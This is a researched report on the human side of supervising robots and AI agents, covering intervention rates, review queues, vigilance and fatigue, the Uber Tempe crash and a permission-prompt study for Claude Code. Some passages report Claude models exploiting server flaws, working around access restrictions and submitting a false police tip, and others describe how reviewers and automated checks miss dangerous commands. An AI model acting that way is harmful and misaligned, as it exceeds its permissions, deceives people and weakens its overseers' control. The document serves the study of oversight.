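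The tasks were also narrow. When HIL-SERL learned to clip a cable, the starting position varied by only 4 centimetres in each direction. *Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested the method with more variation by rebuilding it in a simulation where a robot fits a square nut onto a peg. With the peg fixed and the nut in a narrow area, the policy reached 94% success after 3.1 hours of supervision, compared with 90% with no person involved. The supervisor joined only once the policy had begun to succeed by itself. In three other runs, lasting 12 hours in total, people intervened from the start, and the policy never succeeded in training without help.

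With the nut and peg spread over tens of centimetres, the policy reached only 2% success after 7.9 hours. Towards the end of that run, the person took over in at least 85% of attempts and nearly all attempts succeeded, but the policy alone barely improved. Ankile and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method and did each run only once, so the exact figures are uncertain. The difference between 94% and 2% is still large enough to suggest that "a few hours" applies to narrow tasks.

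### Fewer interventions do not mean less watching

Robotics papers usually measure human effort by the intervention rate, the share of the robot's time steps in which a person is in control. In HIL-SERL's published training curves, this rate falls to 0%, and Luo and colleagues conclude that their method needs less human supervision than HG-DAgger. But the intervention rate leaves out the time a person spends watching without intervening.

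The clearest example is TIDE, a system described in *Training in Deployment* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) that updates a large pretrained robot model while the robot works under supervision. In one task, a two-armed robot learned to put a screwdriver bit into a holder. The recorded training data cover 21.6 minutes of robot operation, and the person was in control for 3.69% of that time, or about 48 seconds. That is 27 seconds of robot operation for every second of control. The true ratio is probably higher, because the person also had to watch failed attempts, which the system discarded. Gu and colleagues list the need for a human supervisor as a limitation of the method.

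The two measures can also improve at different rates. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PACT, a variant of HIL-SERL, and compares the two on five real tasks. PACT gives less credit to the robot's poor actions just before a takeover, and it reduced the average intervention rate from 47.1% to 32.3%.

The table below compares these experiments. It assumes the person watched throughout training and estimates their time in control as the length of training multiplied by the intervention rate.

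| System and task | Time watched | Time in control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL, average of five real tasks | 81 min | 40 min | 58% success |
| PACT, same five tasks | 63 min | 24 min | 82.5% success |
| HIL-SERL, simulated nut, narrow area | 3.1 h | 29 min | 94% success |
| HIL-SERL, simulated nut, wide area | 7.9 h | 3.5 h | 2% success |
| TIDE, screwdriver bit | 22 min | 48 s | 80% of task stages completed |

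PACT reduced the time a person spent in control by about 41%, but the time a person spent watching by only 22%. The comparison also shows that HIL-SERL's results depend heavily on the task and perhaps on the operator. On the hardest of the five tasks, an assembly job, HIL-SERL reached 10% success after 143 minutes, with a person in control for more than half of the steps. In *UniIntervene* (2026), which adds a learned monitor to HIL-SERL, HIL-SERL alone had an average intervention rate of 34.3% and a success rate of 81% on a different set of five tasks.

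Intervention rates usually fall as a policy improves. In *ARMADA* (2025), the rate dropped by 23.3 percentage points over two rounds of further training, compared with 8.8 points for an earlier system called Sirius. How quickly rates fall depends on how hard the task is. When a robot in *Res-HIL* (2026) was trained to put pegs into holes, the rate declined during training on an easy version of the task, but people had to keep helping for longer on a hard one.

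Even the time spent watching the robot can understate the work. Someone has to put the objects back after each attempt and often has to record whether it succeeded. Ankile and colleagues timed one session of 200 attempts at threading a rope through clips. The robot moved for 104 minutes, but the session took 5.2 hours. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) call the need for constant human vigilance a "scalability paradox". They replace the person's takeovers with automatic ones based on a recorded demonstration, though a person still labels the successes.

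### When the person can stop watching

HIL-SERL's supervisor can leave when training ends, because the policy then stops changing and can't forget what it learned. This matches the Pong result, where attempted catastrophes fell to zero once learning was off and the learner always took its most probable action. A system that keeps learning during use has no such end point. Gu and colleagues did not test whether TIDE retains its skills long term.

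An intervention rate of zero is also weak evidence that a policy is safe. HIL-SERL's curves average over 20 attempts, and a robot that fails 5% of the time will still complete 20 in a row about 36% of the time. A perfect score in 100 trials is stronger evidence, but by the statistical rule of three it is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%. That rate may be fine for inserting memory cards but would be far too high for a car.

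Some of the numbers in the formula for human time have improved since 2017. Saunders and colleagues had a person judge each observation separately, while a robot supervisor watches continuous motion. TIDE's robot takes 30 steps per second, so the person spends a thirtieth of a second on each observation instead of 0.8 seconds. With one serious error per 100,000 steps, an error would occur about every 56 minutes, and collecting 120 examples would take 111 hours instead of 111 days. However, the person no longer approves each action before it happens, so some errors will get through.

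This saving is a fixed factor of 24, but errors can become rarer without limit. With one serious error per 10 million steps, the same 120 examples would take 463 days of continuous watching. The paradox still holds for rare and serious errors, though it matters little for a robot that fails often and harmlessly.

One way to reduce the watching needed is to make errors more frequent during training, as Saunders and colleagues did by moving the starting position in Space Invaders. Ankile and colleagues turned this idea into a general method. They noticed that a supervisor becomes "increasingly passive" as the policy improves, although the remaining failures are often concentrated in a few situations. One policy succeeded 86% of the time, and 95% of its failures came from a quarter of the starting positions. A supervisor would see about 14 failures in 100 attempts with random starting positions,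 but about 53 if every attempt started in the difficult quarter.

Nobody knows the difficult quarter in advance, so their method starts some attempts where the policy has just failed and the rest in positions far from any tried before. On three real tasks, the final success rate was 10 to 34 percentage points higher than with HG-DAgger and random starting positions, though part of this gain came from a separate change to the learning algorithm. The share of time under human control was similar for both methods, so theirs produced a better policy from about the same amount of supervision. It works only if someone can recreate the situation in which the failure began, which is easy with a nut on a table but much harder with a car in traffic.

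Another way to reduce the human time each robot needs is to have one person watch several. In *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two people supervised twelve robots. One stayed at a remote-control station and took over individual robots when needed. The other walked among the robots, reset their workspaces and watched all of them continuously for signs of trouble.

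## One supervisor, many decisions: queues and backlogs

When one person covers several robots, as in HELP, two of them may need her at once, and one has to wait. Proposals also have to wait when a single fast system sends a person more than she can judge. By the time she begins to react, the wait has already used up part of the time left before the point of no return.

The drifting car has 1.75 seconds in total, so it can't wait in a queue. Queues suit systems that can pause until the supervisor answers, such as a robot arm that freezes or a coding agent that asks permission before it runs a command.

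### How the wait grows

Queueing theory starts from two rates. The *arrival rate* is the number of requests that come in per hour. The *service rate* is the number a person could judge per hour if she always had one in front of her. The first divided by the second is the *utilisation*, the share of her time that she is busy. In the simplest model, the average time from a request's arrival to its answer is

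*mean time to an answer = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate)*

Suppose a reviewer can handle 120 requests an hour, or one every 30 seconds on average. At 100 arrivals an hour, the mean time to an answer is 1/20 of an hour, or 3 minutes. At 114 arrivals an hour, a 14% increase, the mean time more than triples to 1/6 of an hour, or 10 minutes.

| Arrivals per hour | Utilisation | Mean time to an answer | Answers that take over a minute | Average number of open requests |
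|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50% | 1 min | 37% | 1 |
| 100 | 83% | 3 min | 72% | 5 |
| 114 | 95% | 10 min | 90% | 19 |
| 118 | 98% | 30 min | 97% | 59 |

In the same model, the share of answers that take longer than a time *t* is e^(−(service rate − arrival rate) × t). For one minute at 100 arrivals an hour, that is e^(−20/60), or about 0.72.

At 100 arrivals an hour, the reviewer is idle a sixth of the time, yet the average request waits two and a half minutes before she looks at it. This happens because requests arrive in clumps, and she can't use the quiet periods to work ahead.

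At 120 arrivals an hour or more, the backlog never stabilizes. At 130 an hour, it grows by about 10 requests an hour. After an eight-hour shift, about 80 requests are open, and a new one will wait about 40 minutes.

### What the formula assumes

The formula describes an M/M/1 queue, in which requests arrive independently at a constant average rate. Handling times follow an exponential distribution, with many short ones and a few long ones. One person takes the requests in order and always works at the same average speed. Nobody withdraws a request, the queue has unlimited room, and it has run long enough for the averages to settle.

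Real waits can be shorter or longer than this. If every request took exactly 30 seconds, the wait would halve, and the mean time to an answer at 100 arrivals an hour would be 1.75 minutes. Waits are probably longer for fleets of learning robots, because the robots often share one policy and a change of lighting in a warehouse could make many of them request help in the same minute.

A learning loop also changes how fast requests arrive and how fast the reviewer handles them. Corrections improve the policy, which should reduce later requests, but a backlog delays those corrections. A reviewer under pressure can also work faster by checking each request less carefully, as people tend to do with repeated permission prompts, so a short queue is weak evidence that she is keeping up.

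### Fan-out

The number of robots that one person can supervise is the *fan-out*. A rough ceiling is one divided by the share of time each robot needs help. If each robot works alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help, the ceiling is ten. By the same arithmetic, TIDE's screwdriver-bit robot, which had a person in control 3.69% of the time, would allow a fan-out of 27. HIL-SERL's five real tasks, which had a person in control 47.1% of the time on average, would allow a fan-out of two.

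A supervisor is unlikely to reach these ceilings, which hold only if no two robots ever need help at the same moment and something other than the supervisor notices when a robot is in trouble. If the ten robots that each need one minute of help in ten have problems at random, and the times vary as in the simple queue, on average 7.5 robots will be working, 0.8 will be receiving help and 1.7 will be waiting. The supervisor will still have nothing to do 17% of the time. Waiting robots stand idle but send no new requests, so this backlog can't grow without limit.

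Supervisors respond faster when they share a queue. Two supervisors with separate queues, each receiving 100 cases an hour, answer on average 3 minutes after a case arrives. If they share a single queue of 200 cases an hour, the average falls to about 1.6 minutes, because neither sits idle while the other has a backlog.

### Sharing ten supervisors among a hundred robots

In *Fleet-DAgger*, Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) studied a pool of supervisors shared by a fleet of robots that learns from them. All the robots run the same policy. At each step, the software gives every robot a priority score and assigns free supervisors to the robots with the highest scores. The supervisor either controls the robot remotely, which produces training data, or performs a *hard reset* on a robot that has fallen over or dropped its object and can't continue.

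Their own scoring rule, called C.U.R., prioritizes failed robots, then robots whose policy is uncertain, then robots at risk of failing. At the start of training, however, it leaves failed robots where they are. A robot with little training will soon fail again after a supervisor resets it, so the supervisors' time is better spent producing training data with fewer robots.

The main experiments used 100 simulated robots and ten supervisors, which were trained programs rather than people. The three tasks were walking with a humanoid robot, walking with a four-legged robot and turning a cube with a robot hand. The researchers scored each rule by the fleet's successes relative to the supervisor time used, and C.U.R. scored up to 8.8 times as high as the alternatives.

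They also varied the number of supervisors from 1 to 50. On the two walking tasks, more supervisors produced more successes, but 25 did about as well as 50, and ten achieved the most relative to the time they spent. A single supervisor spent all its time on resets, because the robots failed faster than it could reset them.

In the same paper, a fleet running a humanoid policy trained only on recorded examples fell 11,925 times in 10,000 steps, or about 1.2 times per step. Each reset took five steps, so ten supervisors could keep up, at two resets per step, but one could manage only 0.2. After training with C.U.R., the fleet fell 289 times in 10,000 steps, which one supervisor could handle in about 14% of its time. Training a fleet may therefore take many more staff than running it afterwards.

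The evidence for the scoring rule itself is less consistent than one might conclude from the 8.8. One alternative assigned supervisors to robots at random, with about the same total amount of help. When the researchers later tested the trained policies without further remote control, the humanoid fleet had 771 successes with C.U.R. and 746 with random assignment, but on the cube task random assignment did better, with 7,360 successes against 6,033. A policy that had received a similar amount of extra data as recordings had 0 successes on the humanoid task and 70 on the cube task. Getting help while the robots worked evidently mattered far more to the final policy than which robot got it.

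In a smaller test, two people supervised four real robot arms pushing a cube. C.U.R. again performed best, but only by a small margin. Hoque and colleagues suggest that human supervision made the uncertainty score less useful. A person may choose any of several equally good pushes, and a policy that learns from those choices will look uncertain where it needs no help.

Their model also assumes that supervisors understand every scene immediately and switch between robots with no delay. A real person has to work out what a robot was doing and what went wrong before she can help, which lowers her service rate. The results for ten supervisors therefore probably overstate what ten people could do.

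### Remote help for robotaxis

Robotaxi companies use a similar arrangement. Hoque and colleagues list Waymo and Zoox among the companies whose robots call on people working remotely when the robots are at risk or can't make progress. Waymo has around 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in 15 American metropolitan areas, according to *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026).

The number of staff needed depends on how often each car requests help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 4,000 cars are on the road, each requests help once every two hours, and each answer takes 30 seconds. Those 2,000 requests an hour would keep 17 people busy without a pause. A fleet five times as large would need 84 people, or the same 17 if each car made a fifth as many requests. A company that wants to grow without hiring in proportion has to keep reducing the requests per car.

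A large pool handles independent requests well because bursts tend to average out. Requests with a common cause are harder to handle. Suppose the company employs 30 people per shift, nearly twice the minimum, and a power cut knocks out the traffic lights, so 500 cars send requests at once. The pool can answer 60 requests a minute, but ordinary requests take up 33 of those, so the extra 500 would take almost 20 minutes to clear, and some of the waiting cars might be stopped in junctions.

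### Code review under a doubled load

Coding agents can overload a single user in the same way. In *Running auto mode in production* (2026), a post on Anthropic's product blog for Claude, Molly Vorwerck writes that approving every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, who usually has three or four sessions open at a time, had earlier built a filter that approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person. In the reviewer example, removing 90% of the 114 requests an hour would cut the mean time to an answer from 10 minutes to 33 seconds, assuming the remaining requests took no longer than average to judge, though sensitive ones probably do.

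The best data on an overloaded review queue come from a software company where developers submit each change as a *pull request*, which a colleague can read and comment on before it is merged into the product. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

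Output per developer doubled, from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. Total volume rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had twice as many pull requests. In the simple queue model, any reviewer who had been busy more than half the time would now have a backlog that grows without limit.

That did not happen, because review itself changed.

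| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. The totals are consistent with this. If volume tripled and the share with written comments fell by nearly half, the number of pull requests that received comments rose to about 1.7 times its earlier level, only slightly more than the growth in the number of reviewers. Each person's capacity for careful review seems to have stayed almost fixed, and the company handled the extra pull requests without careful review.

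Delays followed the same pattern. He and colleagues measured the time from a pull request's first saved change to its merge. The slowest tenth took more than about 66 hours at the peak in 2025, and that threshold then fell. For pull requests with a written human review, the threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with about 63 before the rush. These pull requests remained slow, but they made up a smaller share of the work.

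The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. If overloaded reviewers were letting bad code through, developers would be expected to undo more changes. These results are evidence that a queue for human review can overflow without a quick collapse in quality.

The study is weaker evidence that the lost scrutiny did no harm. He and colleagues note that their measures miss defects not yet traced and code that has become harder to maintain. Automated reviewers also took over part of the work, so the study can't show what would have happened if people had faced the load alone. If a learning system had treated the silent approvals as signs of good code, those approvals would have made up a growing share of its feedback.

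### Actions that nobody caught in time

A queue contains only the cases that someone or something has raised. Many AI agents act without asking, and people or programs examine the records later. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *real-time oversight*, which can stop a single output before it does harm, from *systemic oversight*, which looks at behaviour over a longer period to prevent future harm. Only systemic oversight is possible when an agent acts faster than anyone can watch.

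Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several actions of this kind by its Claude models. In some cases a model used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and in others it worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judges that the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

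Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes how, on July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The model's job was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions forbade logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. On a page about the case, it found a tip form and wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

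The tip was marked as spam, and no investigator received it. The police still called the roughly two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". CBS News (2026) reports that Anthropic notified them on October 7, 81 days after the tip. The model never asked for approval, so a backlog of requests did not cause this delay. A corrector who had to approve each form could have stopped the tip, but she would also have had to approve every other form the model filled in.

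The number of records also slows later review. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases. The fourth, from January, was in a set of transcripts that the search missed and Anthropic found only in August.

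Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. At 120 transcripts an hour, the example reviewer would need about 38 working years to read them. The wider search found the same four cases and no others as serious.

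## Attention, boredom and fatigue

A corrector who reacts quickly and has no backlog can still miss an action she was supposed to stop. People tend to blame such misses on fatigue, a word they use for at least four different problems.

Suppose the corrector in the learning car misses a drift in the second hour of her shift. She may be tired from sleeping badly. Even if she is well rested, she may be experiencing a *vigilance decrement*, in which people detect fewer rare events the longer they watch for them. If the car chimes whenever it is unsure, and she has heard 200 harmless chimes, she may have stopped responding to the sound, which is called *habituation*. Or she may trust the car because it has driven this road 70 times without trouble.

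The four problems have different remedies. Sleep relieves tiredness, and a short interruption can reverse a vigilance decrement, but neither gives a person who trusts the car too much a reason to trust it less. The problems often occur together, and few studies separate them cleanly.

### Mackworth's clock

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why British airmen were missing German submarines on their radar screens. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the test he built to imitate their job. A clock hand moved in regular steps across a plain white background and occasionally made a double jump. Volunteers watched for the double jumps for two hours. Their detection rate fell steeply in the first half-hour and more slowly after that.

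Mackworth also tried to stop the decline. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove it. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, which is a problem for any company whose main safeguard is an instruction to stay alert.

A watcher may catch fewer events because she can no longer tell them apart from everything else, or because she has become more reluctant to respond. Signal detection theory, which vigilance researchers took up in the 1960s, distinguishes these two changes. *Sensitivity*, written d′, measures how well the watcher separates real events from harmless ones:

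*d′ = z(share of real events caught) − z(share of harmless events flagged)*

*z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. The *criterion* is the amount of evidence the watcher wants before she responds. In the invented example below, she ends up catching 69% of real events in both cases, but her false alarms rise in one and fall in the other.

| | Real events caught | Harmless events flagged | d′ |
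|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 84% | 16% | 2 |
| Later, with a stricter criterion | 69% | 7% | 2 |
| Later, with lower sensitivity | 69% | 31% | 1 |

Researchers have argued since 1963 about whether people detect fewer targets during a watch because their criterion for reporting one becomes stricter or because they lose sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate find that the criterion often becomes stricter, while the evidence for lost sensitivity is disputed. One reason is that false alarms in these experiments are near zero from the start, so a stricter criterion can only reduce detections, which looks like lost sensitivity. Thomson and colleagues, whose work Klein and Feltmate review, addressed this problem by adding harmless items that closely resembled the targets. When they compared only the targets and the lookalikes, the loss of sensitivity disappeared.

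A stricter criterion can also be a sensible adjustment to how often events occur. An analysis of 30 published studies suggests that people start a watch expecting too many events, then respond less often, closer to the true rate. If correctors do the same, they will become slower to step in as a policy improves, even if they are not tired.

### Too much effort or too little

The oldest debate in this field is between two explanations of why attention declines. According to the *resource depletion* account, watching for rare events is hard work that uses up mental resources faster than the watcher can replace them. According to the *underload* account, the watcher has so little to do that she gets bored and her mind wanders.

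These accounts predict opposite effects of making a task more demanding, and there is evidence for both. Hemmerich and colleagues cite studies in which harder tasks produced a steeper decline, and others in which people did better when the task was more varied or engaging. In one experiment, performance fell under low or high mental load and held steady under moderate load, but later studies have not always reproduced this.

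Supervising a self-driving car seems to be a clear case of underload. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021) cites an analysis of a partly automated car that needed its driver only once every 150 to 250 miles, or every two and a half to four hours at 60 miles per hour. People generally report a lower workload and more mind-wandering after supervising a car in a simulator than after driving it themselves. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* (Chong and Baldwin, 2021) describes an experiment by Körber and colleagues in which the supervisors' pupils steadily shrank during the drive, a sign of falling arousal, and their reactions tended to slow.

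Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi (2024), in *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving*, studied where drivers direct their spare attention. In a simulator, 27 people drove manually for ten minutes and supervised an automated car for another ten, passing billboards with company logos. They looked at more billboards while the car drove itself, and recognised more of them in a surprise memory test afterwards. This fits underload better than depletion, because the drivers had attention to spare and directed it at the billboards.

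The best evidence for depletion in driving comes from an experiment by Greenlee and colleagues, which Jalal Eddine and colleagues summarise. Participants had to press a button when a stopped vehicle was blocking their lane and ignore vehicles that had stopped safely. People who drove by hand did equally well throughout, while those who supervised automated driving got worse at telling dangerous vehicles from safe ones and raised more false alarms. A bored person who has stopped looking should raise fewer false alarms, so boredom alone doesn't explain this result.

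The depletion theory has its own problem, because nobody has said what the resource is. Chong and Baldwin point out that the brain's energy use barely changes when a person goes from resting to working on a task, so it can't simply be running out of fuel. Mackworth's telephone call is also hard to explain by depletion, since a phone call gives a tired mind very little rest. Chong and Baldwin treat depletion and underload as two kinds of fatigue, one from doing too much and one from doing too little. McWilliams and Ward suggest that holding attention on a dull task is itself draining, in which case a supervisor could suffer from both at once.

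Klein and Feltmate doubt that there will ever be a single explanation. In practice, extra activity may help a corrector on an empty motorway but overload her in a city.

Some researchers question whether the decline in attention matters much outside the laboratory. Hancock argues that experimenters create it by forcing people to keep watch in artificial conditions. Hemmerich and colleagues disagree, citing similar declines among military surveillance staff and people supervising automated cars, but they also cite a study in which people reading mammograms showed no loss of sensitivity over time.

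Mammogram readers' decisions can change slightly as they work. Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues (2012), in *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms*, examined more than 170,000 cases read by seven people at an English screening centre. The readers' recall rate, the share of cases they sent for further tests, was 2.3% higher in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten. The difference could reflect a small shift in their threshold for recalling a case, and it doesn't show that anyone missed a cancer. Mammogram readers make a decision on every case, which keeps them busier than someone watching a self-driving car that drives well.

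### Sleepiness at the wheel

Most vigilance experiments try to exclude tiredness, but real supervisors come to work after ordinary nights of sleep. Flynn-Evans, Wong and colleagues (2021), in *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness*, tested 59 people who kept to their usual sleep schedules, which averaged about six hours a night. Each person completed two simulated drives of about 48 minutes in random order, driving in one and supervising the self-driving car with their hands on the wheel in the other.

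The researchers counted slow rolling eye movements, which mark the transition from waking to sleep. They ran the experiment three times with different people, and in the third run the participants listened to music of their choice. In the table, a lapse is a response that took longer than half a second in a five-minute reaction test after the drive.

| Run | Eye movements, driving | Eye movements, supervising | Lapses after driving | Lapses after supervising |
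|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.0 | 14.5 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| Second | 0.8 | 6.9 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| Third, with music | 0.8 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The same people did both drives after the same amount of sleep, so the difference must come from whether they were driving or supervising. Flynn-Evans and colleagues conclude that supervising reveals sleepiness that driving masks. Music seems to have protected people's reactions afterwards, although they still drifted towards sleep more often when supervising. The car never needed help, so the experiment did not measure how many corrections the sleepier supervisors would have missed.

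### The test driver in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a self-driving test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The person in the driver's seat was a professional corrector, employed by Uber to watch an unfinished system, take over when it went wrong and record anything unusual for the developers. The details here come from the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

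The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then switched between several categories. It discarded her earlier movements after each change, so it never predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a crash was imminent. Uber's engineers had designed it to then hold back hard braking for one second, in case of a false alarm, and to rely on the operator during that second. They had also made Volvo's own emergency braking switch off whenever Uber's system was driving.

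The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it, including about five of the last six seconds. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact.

The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding in time to prevent the crash. An attentive corrector probably needs one to three seconds, so she would likely have prevented it, but with little time to spare.

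The investigators ruled out fatigue as an explanation for the crash. The operator had seven hours available for sleep before about noon that day. Her shift had begun almost two and a half hours before the crash, but she had spent only about 45 minutes of it driving. She can't have habituated to a warning, because the car's display showed no alert just before the crash. A vigilance decrement is also a poor explanation, because she was looking at her phone. Earlier in the trip, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight.

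The NTSB's explanation is *automation complacency*, the tendency to monitor a system too little because it rarely fails. The operator had completed this 11.2-mile test route 73 times in self-driving mode, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at noticing failures in systems that seldom fail, so supervisors become less reliable as a system improves.

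Uber's management made this more likely. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, because a new tablet had made it easier to record observations. Every car had a camera pointed at the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. When they did look, they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones between April 2017 and February 2018. The investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this operator's recordings, and Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

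The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor oversight as a contributing factor. Green objects to that order in *Death By Uber 4*. He argues that dozens of uneventful loops made a loss of vigilance inevitable, and that the term "automation complacency" wrongly blames the operator's state of mind. The 18 other violations suggest that the problem went beyond one careless employee. But "inevitable" is too strong a word for a decision to stream a television show at work, and nobody knows how many operators kept watching the road.

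When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two operators in each car and left Volvo's emergency braking on. It also installed cameras that alerted the driver and a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds.

### One dangerous command among many

The operator of the car in Tempe had to notice trouble unprompted. Coding agents instead ask for permission, sometimes hundreds of times a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests to run a command or take a similar step, but reject 39% of the plans it presents.

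People reject plans more often than commands, probably in part because they read plans and approve commands with little scrutiny. But most commands really are harmless, and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them. People can also reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, such as wanting a different feature. The gap shows that users haven't stopped saying no in general. How closely they check a request seems to depend on what they are asked to decide, and plans come up less often and concern something they have an opinion about.

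Many users have turned off most or all permission prompts. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that in practice let almost any command run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Anthropic tested how well people catch a dangerous request by recruiting 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. The researchers also gave the same commands to the automatic check that approves or blocks actions in Claude Code's auto mode.

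The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the automatic check blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic's figures for the disagreements are enough to complete the comparison.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers would have added very little as a second check. They caught six of the 116 commands that got past the software's check, or about 5%, less than half their overall rate. This suggests that commands the software misjudges may also be hard for people to judge, though the numbers are small.

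The testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automatic check's rate did not change with session length.

This decline is the result most relevant to fatigue, but it accounts for only a small part of the failure, most of which was present before the testers had time to get tired or bored. If all the testers had performed at the early rate of 17%, they would have blocked about 179 commands, 36 more than they did, and still approved about 874.

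The experiment may have made people look worse than they are. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if it was damaged. Each saw only one dangerous command, after a run of harmless prompts that gave them good reason to expect another. On the other hand, people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them.

The decline could come from habituation, tiredness, a vigilance decrement or growing trust. A tester who has answered 50 prompts has usually also worked longer and seen more harmless commands. To separate these causes, researchers could show some people 50 prompts in half an hour and others 50 in three hours, or give people a rest before the dangerous command appears. Anthropic does not report whether it randomized when the command appeared, so testers who saw it late may have differed from the others in their tasks or in how quickly they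 clicked.

It also gives no false-alarm rate for either side of the comparison. Someone who refused every prompt would score 100% on this test. Without that rate, readers can't tell whether the testers failed to recognise the danger or saw something odd and didn't bother to object.

Anthropic was assessing its own product in a post announcing that the product would become the default. Some evidence from real use supports its assessment. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer outside Anthropic, accepts in a post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that "confirmation fatigue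 is real", but points out that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

This drop comes from a single paid study and could easily be smaller or larger elsewhere. But the detection rate would have to be far higher than 13.6% before anyone could rely on it.

### Whether supervising wears away skill

Rest and variety can restore a person's attention, but not knowledge they have lost. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that people lose knowledge by working with AI agents.

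The argument in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) starts from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Bainbridge noticed that the more an automated system does, the less its operators practise the work and the less they know about what is going on. They are then least prepared when the system fails and they have to take over.

Mitchell and colleagues think that agents make this worse in three ways:

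- An agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so the overseer falls back on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests.
- Because the agent does the work, she gets less practice at it, and a beginner may never learn it well enough to judge the result.
- If developers treat her approvals as a sign of success, training can favour confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make careful review less likely still.

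They describe the last step as a potential feedback loop. It is a plausible mechanism, but they don't measure it in a deployed agent.

The evidence for lost skill is also weaker than the slogan suggests. It includes developers' reports of feeling distant from the code they review, and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays. The developers' accounts are self-reports, and the essay study does not come close to showing that a programmer will miss a bug. Anthropic's experiment adds little support, because a decline within one session is too fast to be the loss of a professional skill.

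Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections. One is that people will learn to supervise agents, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to assess, while an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise. This shows that supervising agents is harder, but not that people can't learn to do it. Another objection is that clearer explanations and better logs will solve the problem. They agree that these would help, but warn that explanations can be wrong and can increase unearned trust in the agent.

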